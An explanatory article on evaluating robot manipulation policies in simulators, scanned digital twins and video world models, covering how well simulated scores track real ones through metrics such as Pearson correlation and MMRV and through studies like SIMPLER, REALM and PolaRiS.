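# Simulation, scanned rooms and generated scenes for stress-testing robot policies

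## Policies, simulators and measures of agreement

A visuomotor policy is a learned program that maps camera images and a robot's own joint readings to movements. Engineers usually train one on recordings of people steering the robot by hand, after which it moves the arm by itself. Because nobody wrote rules for grasping a cup or opening a drawer, developers have no rules to inspect for likely failures and must run the policy to find them. Stress-testing means running a policy under many controlled conditions, such as dim light, a moved object or an unfamiliar mug, to learn how often it fails, where, and with what consequences. Much of this testing now takes place off the robot, in physics simulators, scanned copies of rooms and video produced by generative models.

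Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are visuomotor policies that also take a written or spoken instruction. They are usually built on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over actions given the robot's observation at time t. The observation oₜ contains the camera images, the instruction and the joint readings. Aₜ is a "chunk" of several future actions, because planning a few steps at once slows the build-up of small errors. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then takes a new observation and computes the next chunk.

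Because of this loop, a policy has to be tested on images that respond to its actions, not on a fixed set of photographs. Each new image depends on what the robot has just done, so a slightly misplaced gripper leads to a view that the policy may never have seen in training, and then to a worse movement. A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to end, real or simulated, and the success rate is the fraction of attempted rollouts that succeed. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of simulation for robot learning, warn that the success rate is most meaningful when the starting conditions vary properly between rollouts. They add that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness and in how serious their failures are.

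### Why homes are hard to test in

A home contains more combinations of objects, layouts, lighting and instructions than anyone can try. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varied only the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height (three values) and the camera viewpoint (three), which gives 1,089 possible combinations for a single task. Running each one 15 times would take 16,335 rollouts. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a study with a low-cost arm, measured a median of 38 seconds per rollout for the quickest policies. At that pace, the rollouts would take more than 170 hours, not counting the time a person needs to put the objects back.

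Liao and colleagues report that policies are usually tested with fewer than 15 rollouts per task. If a policy succeeds in 9 of 15, its measured success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) runs from about 36% to 80%. Conditions can also change between trials. Hickok mentions a bank of robot arms, set up for parallel testing, where a camera slipped out of alignment and objects wore down during the evaluation.

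Trials can also do harm. In *OopsieVerse*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for household damage, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) sort the common kinds into mechanical (a cracked egg), thermal (a burnt toy) and fluid (water in a laptop). The robot itself can break too. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MANIGUARD*, a benchmark that checks safety rules during household tasks, that a policy may cause spills, tipping or collisions while carrying out an ordinary instruction in an ordinary scene. Testers therefore have good reason not to cause the most important failures deliberately.

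### What each kind of simulation computes

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and robot joint, along with masses and friction coefficients. At each small time step it takes the robot's commanded movement, calculates the forces wherever bodies touch, and solves the equations of motion for the next state. A renderer then draws what the cameras would see, and the policy responds to those images. In Hickok's set-up the physics advances 240 times a second and the policy acts 30 times a second, so there are eight physics steps per action. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, but to run faster, simulators replace them with point contacts or with springs and dampers. As Aljalbout and colleagues note, this can produce unstable grasps that have no physical cause. Because the simulator stores the exact position of every object, a program can score the rollout. In Hickok's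 "next to" task, for example, the moved object must come to rest within two inches of its neighbour.

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular real scene. It usually runs on the same physics as other simulated scenes, but its shapes, appearance and starting positions come from measuring a real room and the things in it. Some twins draw their images by Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) lists each object's centre of mass, inertia and friction among the things a faithful twin needs, and these are laborious to measure. The paper instead proposes using a scene just realistic enough that scores in it rise and fall with scores on the real robot.

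A video world model is a generative model that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. It learns how scenes change from large collections of video, and it keeps no explicit list of objects, masses or forces. To test a policy, developers start from a real camera image. The policy chooses actions, the model generates the frames that would follow, the policy reacts to those frames, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), each rollout began with the first frames from the robot's four cameras and lasted eight seconds, and people watched the generated video and marked success or failure. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, see the main advantage in simulating soft things such as cloth, which physics engines handle badly. The main drawback is hallucination, in which objects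 appear, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways. Damage is also hard to assess because the video contains no contact force that a tester could compare with, for example, the strength of a glass.

Robotics has long used simulators to train policies, which is easily confused with using them for testing. When a policy trained in simulation moves to hardware, the usual worry is that it has learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics. In real-to-sim evaluation, a policy trained on real data runs in simulation to predict how it would do on the real robot. This policy has had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator, but everything there looks and moves slightly differently from its training data, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. The sim-to-real gap consists of the differences between simulation and reality that make a policy behave differently in each. Two environments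 can differ in many details that a given policy ignores, and Aljalbout and colleagues argue that only the resulting difference in the policy's performance needs to be small.

To measure that difference, researchers use paired evaluation, running the same policy from matched starting conditions in simulation and on the robot. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a practical way to match these conditions. The researchers generated the starting positions in simulation, rendered them from the real camera's viewpoint and overlaid the image on the live camera feed. An operator then moved the real objects until they lined up with the image.

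### Four things a simulated test might predict

A simulated test can be right about one thing and badly wrong about another. Its predictions of real-world results should therefore be assessed separately for the ranking of policies, the failure rate, the conditions that cause failure, and the rate of damage.

A team choosing between two versions of its own policy needs only to know which ranks higher. Li and colleagues explicitly aimed for this, seeking a signal for improving policies rather than a one-to-one copy of real behaviour.

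Someone deciding whether a robot may work unattended in a kitchen needs to know its failure rate, which a correct ranking of policies does not provide. Hickok ran five policies, all trained without real data from the test set-up, on 45 matched layouts. The simulator ranked them in the same order as the real arm did, but overstated the success rate of every one by 9 to 31 percentage points. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, failed 44% of its simulated rollouts and 76% of its real ones. Simulators can also understate success. In *DREAM* (2026), which ran three policies inside a reconstructed scene, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, though the ranking was again correct.

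To find out what to fix in a policy, a developer can make controlled changes to the scene, called perturbations, and measure which ones hurt performance most. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five VLAs in three simulators and on a real arm. It scaled the harm from each kind of perturbation from 0 for a policy's least damaging kind to 1 for its most damaging. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects scored 1.0 on average and changed layouts 0.68. In VLA-Arena, one of the simulators, changed layouts scored 1.0 and unfamiliar objects about 0.3. Yet VLA-Arena ranked the five policies quite well when only layouts changed. A developer relying on it could therefore have picked a good policy but worked on the wrong weakness.

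Damage has to be measured separately from success, because a robot can complete a task and still break something. A common measure is the safety violation rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot breaks a stated safety rule, whether or not it completes the task. Peng and colleagues found violations in 6 to 21% of the successful simulated rollouts of the policies they had fine-tuned. They also compared simulation with a real arm across twelve matched combinations of policy, task and condition. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Most simulators do not allow this comparison because, as Balaji and colleagues observe, they do not measure damage.

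### Three measures of agreement

Studies of simulated testing nearly always report one or more of three statistics. Let each of N policies have a simulated success rate xᵢ and a real one yᵢ, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on the line's slope or intercept, as long as the line slopes upwards.

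The Spearman rank correlation throws away the scores and keeps the order. If dᵢ is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank on the robot, and no two policies tie, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from Li and colleagues, who introduced it with SIMPLER, their suite of simulated test scenes. They had two complaints about r. It penalises a simulator that orders the policies correctly but along a curve, and it swings wildly when the policies are all about equally good, since small differences in real scores are then mostly noise. Spearman's ρ cures the first complaint but leaves a version of the second: swapping two policies that really succeed 50% and 52% of the time costs as much as swapping two neighbours in the ranking at 20% and 80%. Their measure therefore weights each mistake by what it would cost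 in real performance:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest real performance difference among the misordered pairs that include it, then averages these values over all policies, so a perfect score is 0.

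An invented example shows the three at work. Suppose that three policies have these success rates:

| Policy (invented) | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 85% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The real scores differ from their mean of 50 by 20, 10 and −30 points, and the simulated scores differ from their mean of 68.3 by 11.7, 16.7 and −28.3. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1,250, and dividing by √(1,400 × 1,216.7), or about 1,305, gives r = 0.96. The simulated scores put A and B in the wrong order, so two ranks are off by one and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The real scores of A and B differ by 10 points, which counts once for each of them, and C is ranked correctly, so MMRV = (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.067.

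By the usual standards of this literature 0.96 and 0.067 are good results. But policy B fails 40% of the time on the real robot and 15% of the time in the simulator. Anyone who took the simulated figure at face value would expect fewer than half as many failures as would actually occur. If one subtracts 30 points from every simulated score, B's simulated failure rate jumps to 45%, and r, ρ and MMRV do not move at all. They cannot register an error that all the policies share. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies inside a video world model, adds a statistic that can: the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success. In the example it is about 18 points. (It has its own blind spot, since an overestimate for one policy can cancel an underestimate for another.)

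A simulator can have a low MMRV even if it ranks policies badly, provided their real success rates are close. Suppose three more invented policies have real success rates of 50, 52 and 54%, and a simulator ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Its ρ is −1, the worst possible, but its MMRV is 0.033, half that of the example above. MMRV is designed to penalize mistakes between nearly equal policies only lightly, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the policies' real success rates are.

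### How little a few policies establish

Most paired studies compare only a handful of policies, because each one needs its own real trials. This makes r less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3) for N policies. For r = 0.95 and five policies, z is 1.83 and its standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.45 to 3.22, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.42 to 0.997, so either an excellent simulator or a mediocre one could have produced the 0.95. With twenty policies, the interval for the same r would be about 0.88 to 0.98. The calculation is a little optimistic because it treats the policies as random draws from a bell-shaped population, which is not how researchers choose them.

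DREAM reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, one for each of its two tasks, but each is based on only three policies. With three policies the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. A perfect ranking of three policies is also weak evidence, because a simulator that ordered them at random would get it right one time in six. For five policies the chance is one in 120, so Hickok's exact ranking is hard to attribute to luck. Even so, the 95% interval for MMRV ran from 0 to 0.169 after allowing for noise in the rollouts.

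Correlation depends on which policies a study includes as well as how many. *Tacinf* (2026), a study of robots with touch sensors, reports r = 0.998 over eight policy variants. Two of these never succeeded, and without them r is 0.961. That is still high, but it is about twenty times as far from 1 (0.039 rather than 0.002). Any reasonable simulator would have reproduced those two policies' failure, so including a few policies that always fail is an easy way to raise a study's correlation, even unintentionally.

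The meaning of a correlation between simulated and real scores depends on what each data point represents. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy's simulated and real scores task by task, so its correlation shows whether the same tasks are hard in both settings, not which of two policies is better. The correlation was 0.96 on general manipulation and fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, so it pooled all 16 method-task pairs to get a steadier figure. But if some tasks are easy in both settings and others are hard in both, pooling gives a high r even when the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within every task. The same study avoids this problem by computing MMRV separately for each task and then averaging, though each task's value is based on only four methods.

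Running more simulated rollouts takes little effort but removes only part of the uncertainty. In the Gaussian splatting study of soft objects, the correlation between simulated and real success rates stabilized as the number of simulated episodes grew, and its lowest value was 0.897. The real success rates still came from trials in which a person reset the table by hand.

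## Physics simulators matched to the robot

One way to make simulated tests agree with real ones is to copy the real scene in full detail. Researchers had done this for self-driving cars and for robots that navigate buildings. Li and colleagues, who released SIMPLER in 2024, considered this impractical for robot arms, partly because digital artists usually have to make the shapes and materials by hand. They instead built scenes that were "merely realistic enough" to rank policies correctly.

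### The case for "realistic enough"

An error that lowers every policy's score by about the same amount leaves the ranking correct, so effort should go into fixing errors that hurt some policies more than others. Li and colleagues focused on two such errors. A simulated arm may move differently from the real one when given the same command, and simulated camera images may look different from the photographs the policy learned from. They used rough values for masses and friction, some from a web search or GPT-4.

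They then tested whether the rough values mattered, using a task in which the robot picks up an empty drinks can. They varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction coefficient from 0.25 to 2. Policies' success rates shifted by up to 15%, but the Pearson correlation with real results stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, and the MMRV did not change. Switching simulators changed the scores much more. RT-1, a Google robot policy, picked up the can in 85% of real trials, 90% of trials in the original simulator and 41% in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, using versions of the scene with randomly varied appearance. Yet the correlation with real results across policies was 0.96 in the first simulator and 0.97 in the second. Either simulator would have been adequate for ranking the policies, but RT-1's failure rate in Isaac Sim was about four times its real one.

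The argument fails if the remaining errors affect some policies more than others, as Li and colleagues found with Octo-Base, an open-source policy. It never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected colour schemes. RT-1-X, trained on the same dataset, was much less sensitive. To see whether this was a quirk of the simulator, the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0% and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%. The simulator had correctly predicted that Octo-Base was more fragile, but that fragility means a slightly wrong arm colour in simulation can push it down the ranking.

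### Fitting the simulated arm

A policy outputs a target position, and a controller turns it into forces at the joints. The simulated controller has a stiffness, which sets how hard it pulls a joint towards its target, and a damping, which sets how strongly it resists motion. Li and colleagues first copied the real controller's values. When they replayed the commands from a recorded grasp, the simulated gripper missed the can.

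They therefore fitted the values to recordings. Each recording contains a sequence of commands and the gripper's position xᵢ and orientation Rᵢ at each of T steps. Running the same commands in simulation, with no policy reacting to the result, gives a second path, x′ᵢ and R′ᵢ. For stiffness p and damping d, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert_2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\lVert R_i-R'_i\rVert_F}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

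The first term of the loss is the average distance between the two paths, and the second is the average of half the angle between the two orientations. The researchers searched for the best p and d by simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective as it goes on, and ran it three times over narrowing ranges. They used recordings from existing public datasets. The fit reduced the loss to 0.131. When they deliberately used worse settings, with losses of 0.267 and 0.432, the MMRV on the can task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100.

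### Matching the camera images

Li and colleagues made the background from the first frame of a real test video, using an image-editing tool to erase the robot and the movable objects. They then pasted in the simulated robot and objects, which they could cut out exactly because the simulator records which object each pixel belongs to. When a simulated object's surface looked wrong, they found the object in a real photograph, turned the simulated model until its outline matched, and projected the photograph's colours onto it. A real arm's colours also shift as it moves under the lights, so for one robot they made four colour versions and averaged the results.

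Correcting only some parts of a simulated scene can be worse than correcting none. In a comparison of three policies opening and closing drawers, the uncorrected scene had an MMRV of 0.087, and its simulated success rates were off by 27 points on average. Adding a photographic background and correcting both the drawers and the arm reduced these to 0.050 and 14 points. With the same background and drawers but an uncorrected arm, the MMRV was 0.142, higher than in the uncorrected scene. Li and colleagues suspect that a scene with mismatched parts confuses a policy more than a uniformly artificial one.

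### SIMPLER's results

The conference version of the paper includes more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots. They were Google's mobile robot, which has a camera in its head, and the WidowX, a smaller arm filmed by a fixed camera.

| Task | Robot | Policies | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | Google | 6 | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | Google | 6 | 0.855 | 0.111 |
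| Open or close a drawer | Google | 6 | 0.915 | 0.055 |
| Open a drawer, put an apple in | Google | 6 | 0.969 | 0.000 |
| Put a spoon on a towel | WidowX | 3 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | WidowX | 3 | 0.575 | 0.111 |
| Stack two blocks | WidowX | 3 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | WidowX | 3 | 0.990 | 0.000 |

These results are good compared with the easier alternative of measuring how closely a policy's predicted actions match recorded human ones. That measure's correlation with real success did not exceed 0.47 on any of the eight tasks, and it was negative on the four WidowX tasks.

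Some of the figures are weaker than they look. The perfect correlation for stacking blocks comes from three policies, two of which never succeeded in simulation or in reality. The third stacked the blocks in 3 of 24 real trials, so any success in simulation would have given r = 1. Of the six policies tested on the "move near" task, Octo-Base succeeded in 35% of real trials and a barely trained version of RT-1 in under 2%. The simulator gave them 4% and 5%, reversing their order. That one error, which again involves Octo-Base, accounts for the whole MMRV of 0.111.

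SIMPLER also did well at showing what makes a policy fail. For a version of RT-1 trained without altered images, moving the camera lowered success by 47 points in simulation and 46 in an earlier real experiment. Changing the lighting lowered it by 6 points in simulation and 8 in reality. For a second version, trained with altered images, the camera again mattered most in both simulation and reality.

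Li and colleagues wrote that "a simulator will always be an imperfect proxy for the real world" and did not propose replacing real trials. Their scenes contained mostly rigid objects, lacked realistic shadows and worked only with fixed cameras. Simulation did let them finish one test that they could not finish on hardware. Operators stopped the barely trained version of RT-1 after two real drawer trials because it seemed likely to damage the robot, and the researchers recorded its real success rate as 0%. In simulation, it completed the whole test and succeeded 14% of the time.

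### Newer policies and wrist cameras

SIMPLER's policies date from 2022 to 2024. Jain, Zhang and colleagues write in *POLARIS* that SIMPLER does not correlate strongly with real performance for more recent generalist policies, meaning VLAs intended for many tasks and places. They cite the paper that introduced OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and did not test SIMPLER themselves. They could not have tested it with their own five policies, because each takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The camera's view of the room changes as the wrist moves, but SIMPLER's background is a single pasted photograph.

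In *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) randomly shifted either the wrist camera or the external one while three VLAs did two simple tasks. The policies succeeded 85%, 45% and 50% of the time with the external camera shifted, but only 60%, 25% and 10% of the time with the wrist camera shifted. A simulator that gets the wrist view wrong is therefore likely to misjudge these policies.

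Jain and colleagues' own measurements showed weak agreement between real performance and scores on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that VLA developers often use. LIBERO is not designed to match a real scene, and developers normally train policies on its simulated demonstrations before testing them. After that training, nearly all of the five policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. This is evidence against using a generic benchmark to rank policies, but it has little bearing on SIMPLER's method. Jain and colleagues' alternative rebuilds a filmed room by Gaussian splatting. Like SIMPLER, it matches the real scene, but it can render that scene from any angle.

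### REALM and RoboDojo

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) keeps SIMPLER's fitted controller but replaces the pasted photographs with fully rendered scenes, so that policies can use several cameras. It models one robot, the DROID set-up common in research labs, which has a seven-joint arm with cameras beside it and on its wrist. The team rewrote the robot's controller in Isaac Sim and fitted 14 values, the friction and motor inertia of each joint, by minimising the squared difference between real and simulated joint angles. They used only three recordings because replaying them in the simulator was slow.

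REALM has ten tasks and 15 perturbations. Some perturbations change only the image, such as blur, lighting, extra objects or a shifted camera. Some reword the instruction, for example by describing an object by its use. Others change what the arm must do, for example by making the object heavier. Each rollout gets a score from 0 to 1 for the stages it completes. The stages of putting an object in a container are reaching it, grasping it, lifting it, moving it close to the container and placing it inside.

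To validate the simulator, the researchers ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five of the perturbations. They built a digital cousin of their own lab bench, which was not in the policies' training data. They report a strong correlation, a low MMRV, and simulated scores close to the real ones. If the close match in scores holds up elsewhere, it improves on SIMPLER, because it concerns the size of the scores as well as their order. But the scores measure partial progress, so policies with similar scores can have different failure rates. For example, a policy that always lifts the object but never gets it near the container scores 0.6 and fails every time. The paired trials also left out the reworded instructions.

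With the simulator validated to that extent, Sedlacek and colleagues ran all three policies through every task and perturbation. Unfamiliar objects changed the scores most, followed by moved objects, and lighting and blur changed them least. Unfamiliar objects also did the most harm on the real arm in *A Practical Recipe*, the comparison of five VLAs that tested REALM and SIMPLER independently. One of REALM's three policies, GR00T N1.5, did so badly in the unaltered scenes that the researchers could learn little from perturbing them, since a stress test needs a policy that usually succeeds to begin with.

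*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the range of tasks. Its 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot fall into five groups: generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. In one memory task, the robot must remember an object carried away by a conveyor belt and later pick a matching one. In the 12 generalisation tasks, half the rollouts change the background, lighting and target objects and scatter up to 25 other objects on the table. A further 18 tasks run on three kinds of real two-armed robot.

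RoboDojo reports both simulated and real scores, but it cannot show how well the simulated scores predict the real ones. Chen and colleagues chose not to match the simulated tasks to the real ones, which they present as a complement that exposes policies to sensor noise, imprecise motors and difficult contact. They also supply separate training data for each set of tasks, 3,500 simulated demonstrations and 1,800 real ones. A method may therefore be tested as one network in simulation and a different one on the robot. A gap between its two scores could come from the simulator, the tasks or the training data.

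### Labour, speed and repeatability

The controller has to be fitted once for each robot and can then be reused in later scenes, but the fitting was laborious enough that Sedlacek and colleagues supported only one robot. Each new scene in SIMPLER also requires someone to find or scan a 3D model of every object, resize it, correct its colours, choose a density and friction, clean up the background photograph, and adjust the simulated camera until the edges of the table line up with the real ones. Li and colleagues found the cabinet hardest because they had to measure it and model its drawers by hand.

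RoboLab avoids most of this by not copying any particular room. A language model proposes an arrangement of ready-made objects, a program works out their positions, and the simulator lets everything settle under gravity and rejects the scene if an object slides more than about two centimetres. Yang and colleagues say a new scene takes minutes to make. They ranked four policies by their success on RoboLab's 120 tasks and got the same order as the policies' ratings in RoboArena, a network of real test stations that compares policies in blind trials. A random ordering of four policies would match one time in 24, so this is modest evidence that a simulator can rank policies without copying the place where they will work. The comparison doesn't estimate how often a policy would fail in a particular kitchen.

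Once a scene exists, rollouts take little time. A single SIMPLER scene on one consumer graphics card runs about seven times faster than the real robot, and RoboDojo runs many different scenes at once. Sedlacek and colleagues ran about 12,000 simulated rollouts. Their policies typically took 20 to 30 seconds to finish a task, so a single real arm would have needed at least 78 hours, not counting the time to reset the table.

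More rollouts also make each estimate more precise. RoboDojo uses 50 rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on real robots. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time in both, the 95% interval is about 46% to 72% for the simulated rate and 31% to 83% for the real one. However, the narrower interval doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the real robot.

Simulated scenes also start the same way every time, so differences between policies do not depend on how carefully someone reset the table. To approximate this on real robots, Chen and colleagues fixed the cameras, lights and arms to a frame and used an image overlay to reset the table. They also had three people score each trial without knowing which policy they were watching. But identical scenes let developers tune a policy to the test. Chen and colleagues publish RoboDojo's main layouts, and they also run submitted policies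 on a hidden set to catch those that do well only on the published ones.

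## Scanned copies of real rooms

RoboLab's ready-made scenes can rank policies, but someone who wants a robot in one particular kitchen needs to know whether it will cope with that kitchen's worktop, lighting and mugs. Jain and colleagues give this as a main reason for copying real places, since a good average over many scenes can hide a failure in one of them. Until recently the obstacle was labour. SIMPLER's scenes needed hand-modelled cabinets and hand-corrected colours, and their pasted backgrounds ruled out wrist cameras. If it works, a scan removes both the manual work and the limit on wrist cameras, because it produces a full 3D scene that the simulator can render from wherever the wrist is.

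### How PolaRiS turns a video into a simulator

To use PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues' system, a person first films the scene for two to five minutes, moving slowly to avoid blur and keeping a printed board of chequered squares and coded markers in the scene. A program called COLMAP matches details across overlapping frames to work out where the camera was for each one. Images from one camera cannot fix the scale, since a doll's house filmed from nearby looks like a real house filmed from further away, so the board, whose dimensions are known, sets the scene's size and orientation.

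The next step is Gaussian splatting. PolaRiS uses a version called 2D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large collection of flat, soft-edged discs. Each disc j has five parameters:

$$g_j=(\mu_j,\;R_j,\;S_j,\;c_j,\;\alpha_j)$$

Here μ is the position of the disc's centre, R the direction it faces, S its width along two axes (it has no thickness), c its colour, which may change with the viewing angle, and α its opacity. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera through that pixel and blends the discs it crosses, from nearest to furthest:

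$$C=\sum_j c_j\,w_j\prod_{k<j}(1-w_k)$$

The weight wⱼ is the disc's opacity, reduced according to how far from the centre the line crosses it. A nearly opaque disc in front therefore hides whatever lies behind it. Because every step of the calculation is differentiable, the computer can compare a drawn image Î with the real frame I from the same camera position and adjust all the discs to shrink the difference. In Jain and colleagues' preprint of December 2025, the loss to minimise over N frames is

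$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat I_i-I_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda_{\text{dist}}\mathcal{R}_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_{\text{norm}}\mathcal{R}_{\text{norm}}$$

The first penalty, R_dist, grows when the discs along a line of sight are spread out in depth instead of forming a thin layer. The second penalty, R_norm, grows when the discs face a different way from the surface they form. Without these penalties, the discs could reproduce every frame and still not form a definite surface, which a simulated gripper needs to touch anything.

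The discs are not solid, so PolaRiS computes depth from them at many viewpoints, merges the results into a grid that stores each point's distance to the nearest surface, and builds a mesh of small triangles where that distance crosses zero. Isaac Sim calculates contact with the mesh, while the policy's camera images show the discs.

PolaRiS scans the robot from a separate video and attaches each disc in that scan to one rigid part of the arm. The arm's known geometry gives the rotation R_ℓ(q) and shift t_ℓ(q) of part ℓ at joint angles q. A disc centred at μ then moves to R_ℓ(q)μ + t_ℓ(q), so the scanned arm bends as the simulated one does. The scan and attachment have to be done only once for each type of robot.

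Jain and colleagues found it slow and tedious to extract complete object shapes from video, so the user instead photographs each object from a few angles. TRELLIS, a generative model, then produces a textured 3D shape, including any sides the photos don't show. The user places the objects in the scene with a graphical editor and writes a rule for success, such as that the tape must end up inside the container.

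Filming takes 5 to 10 minutes, and automated reconstruction takes about 30 minutes on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, according to the preprint. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's work and is usually ready within an hour.

### Adapting the policy to the copy

Policies did worse in these copies than on the real robot. In their preprint, Jain and colleagues looked for the cause by running one VLA, π0-FAST, on the real arm while simulating one part of the loop. When the policy saw real images but the arm followed joint movements that the simulator had calculated, performance did not drop. When the arm's movements were real but the policy saw simulated images, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. The researchers suspect that small differences in lighting, flaws in the splats and missing shadows between objects caused the drop.

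Fine-tuning each policy on some simulated data made its results in simulation correlate better with its real results. Without any fine-tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in which people steered the simulated arm in 15 other scanned scenes, which shared no objects or tasks with the test scenes. Each policy trained for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of 10% simulated and 90% real data, though a few hundred steps, which usually take under 25 minutes, were enough to improve the correlation substantially. Adding demonstrations from the test scenes made little difference, which supports the view that the extra training gets a policy used to the simulator's images and does not teach it the task. Training for too long, in runs of up to 10,000 steps, made the correlation worse.

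The network in the simulator therefore differs slightly from the one on the robot, which runs without the fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues accept this as long as every policy goes through the same procedure. That is reasonable for ranking policies but a weakness for stress-testing. For example, a policy that misjudges glare might lose that fault during fine-tuning and then pass a test in the scanned copy that it would fail in the real kitchen.

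### What the paired tests found

The paired tests used six scenes, each with its own task: putting food in a bowl, stacking blocks on a tray, moving a sponge into a pan, setting a cup on a cutting board, and putting scissors and tape into containers. In each scene, each of five VLAs made 20 real rollouts on the DROID robot (600 in total) and 50 simulated rollouts. A person scored the real rollouts and a program scored the simulated ones, both giving points for each completed step. A robot that puts away one of two foods and leaves the other on the table scores 0.75, so, as with REALM, the scores are not success rates.

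The 2026 conference version reports an average correlation of 0.83, down from 0.90 in the preprint for the same six tasks. It adds a fifth policy, an early training checkpoint of π0, and states that the real robot ran the policies without fine-tuning. It also estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling the recorded rollouts 500 times and recalculating the correlation each time. Resampling adds noise to every score, which tends to lower the correlation, and there is some sign that this explains part of the drop. The lowest correlation for any single scene is 0.81 in both versions, and the conference version specifies that this figure was calculated without resampling. If the 0.83 average were also calculated without resampling, the other five scenes would have to average only slightly above 0.81, although one scene reached 0.99 in the preprint. The added policy could also have lowered those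 scenes' correlations, so the cause of the drop remains uncertain.

The difference matters less than it seems, because a correlation of 0.83 across five policies in one scene has a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.99 by the Fisher formula. Averaging over six scenes makes the figure steadier, but all six use the same five policies.

Jain and colleagues stress that the correlation between simulated and real scores held in each scene separately. That alone does not show that a copy captures something peculiar to its own room, because if the same policy wins nearly everywhere, a copy of any room will rank it first. Showing that would require comparing the simulated scores from one room with the real scores from another and finding a clearly worse match. An experiment with cruder copies gives some reason to doubt that the copies capture much that is peculiar to their rooms. The researchers replaced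 splatting with ordinary ray-traced rendering, or stripped the surface textures from the scenes, and fine-tuned the policies on matching data. The scores still correlated decently with real ones. Splatting did best, but much of the ranking evidently did not depend on the room's exact appearance.

The copies are worse at predicting a policy's absolute performance. Jain and colleagues see "lots of room for improvement" here, and one policy, PaliGemma-binning, did worse in simulation than its real scores suggested, even after fine-tuning. Errors in the physics also shift the scores. When the researchers randomly varied object mass and friction by up to 20% and the arm's controller settings by up to 10%, the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher, but every policy's score fell.

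PolaRiS scores also correlate closely with those from RoboArena, the network of real test stations (r = 0.98). This correlation is based on average scores for four policies, because RoboArena had no results for the early checkpoint of π0, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to above 0.99. Jain and colleagues add that their scenes contain only rigid objects and cover a small part of what RoboArena tests. The correlation supports using PolaRiS to rank policies in general, much as RoboLab's match with RoboArena supported RoboLab, which doesn't copy any real room. It provides little evidence on whether a scan of one kitchen predicts what happens in that kitchen.

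### Plush toys, rope and a plastic block

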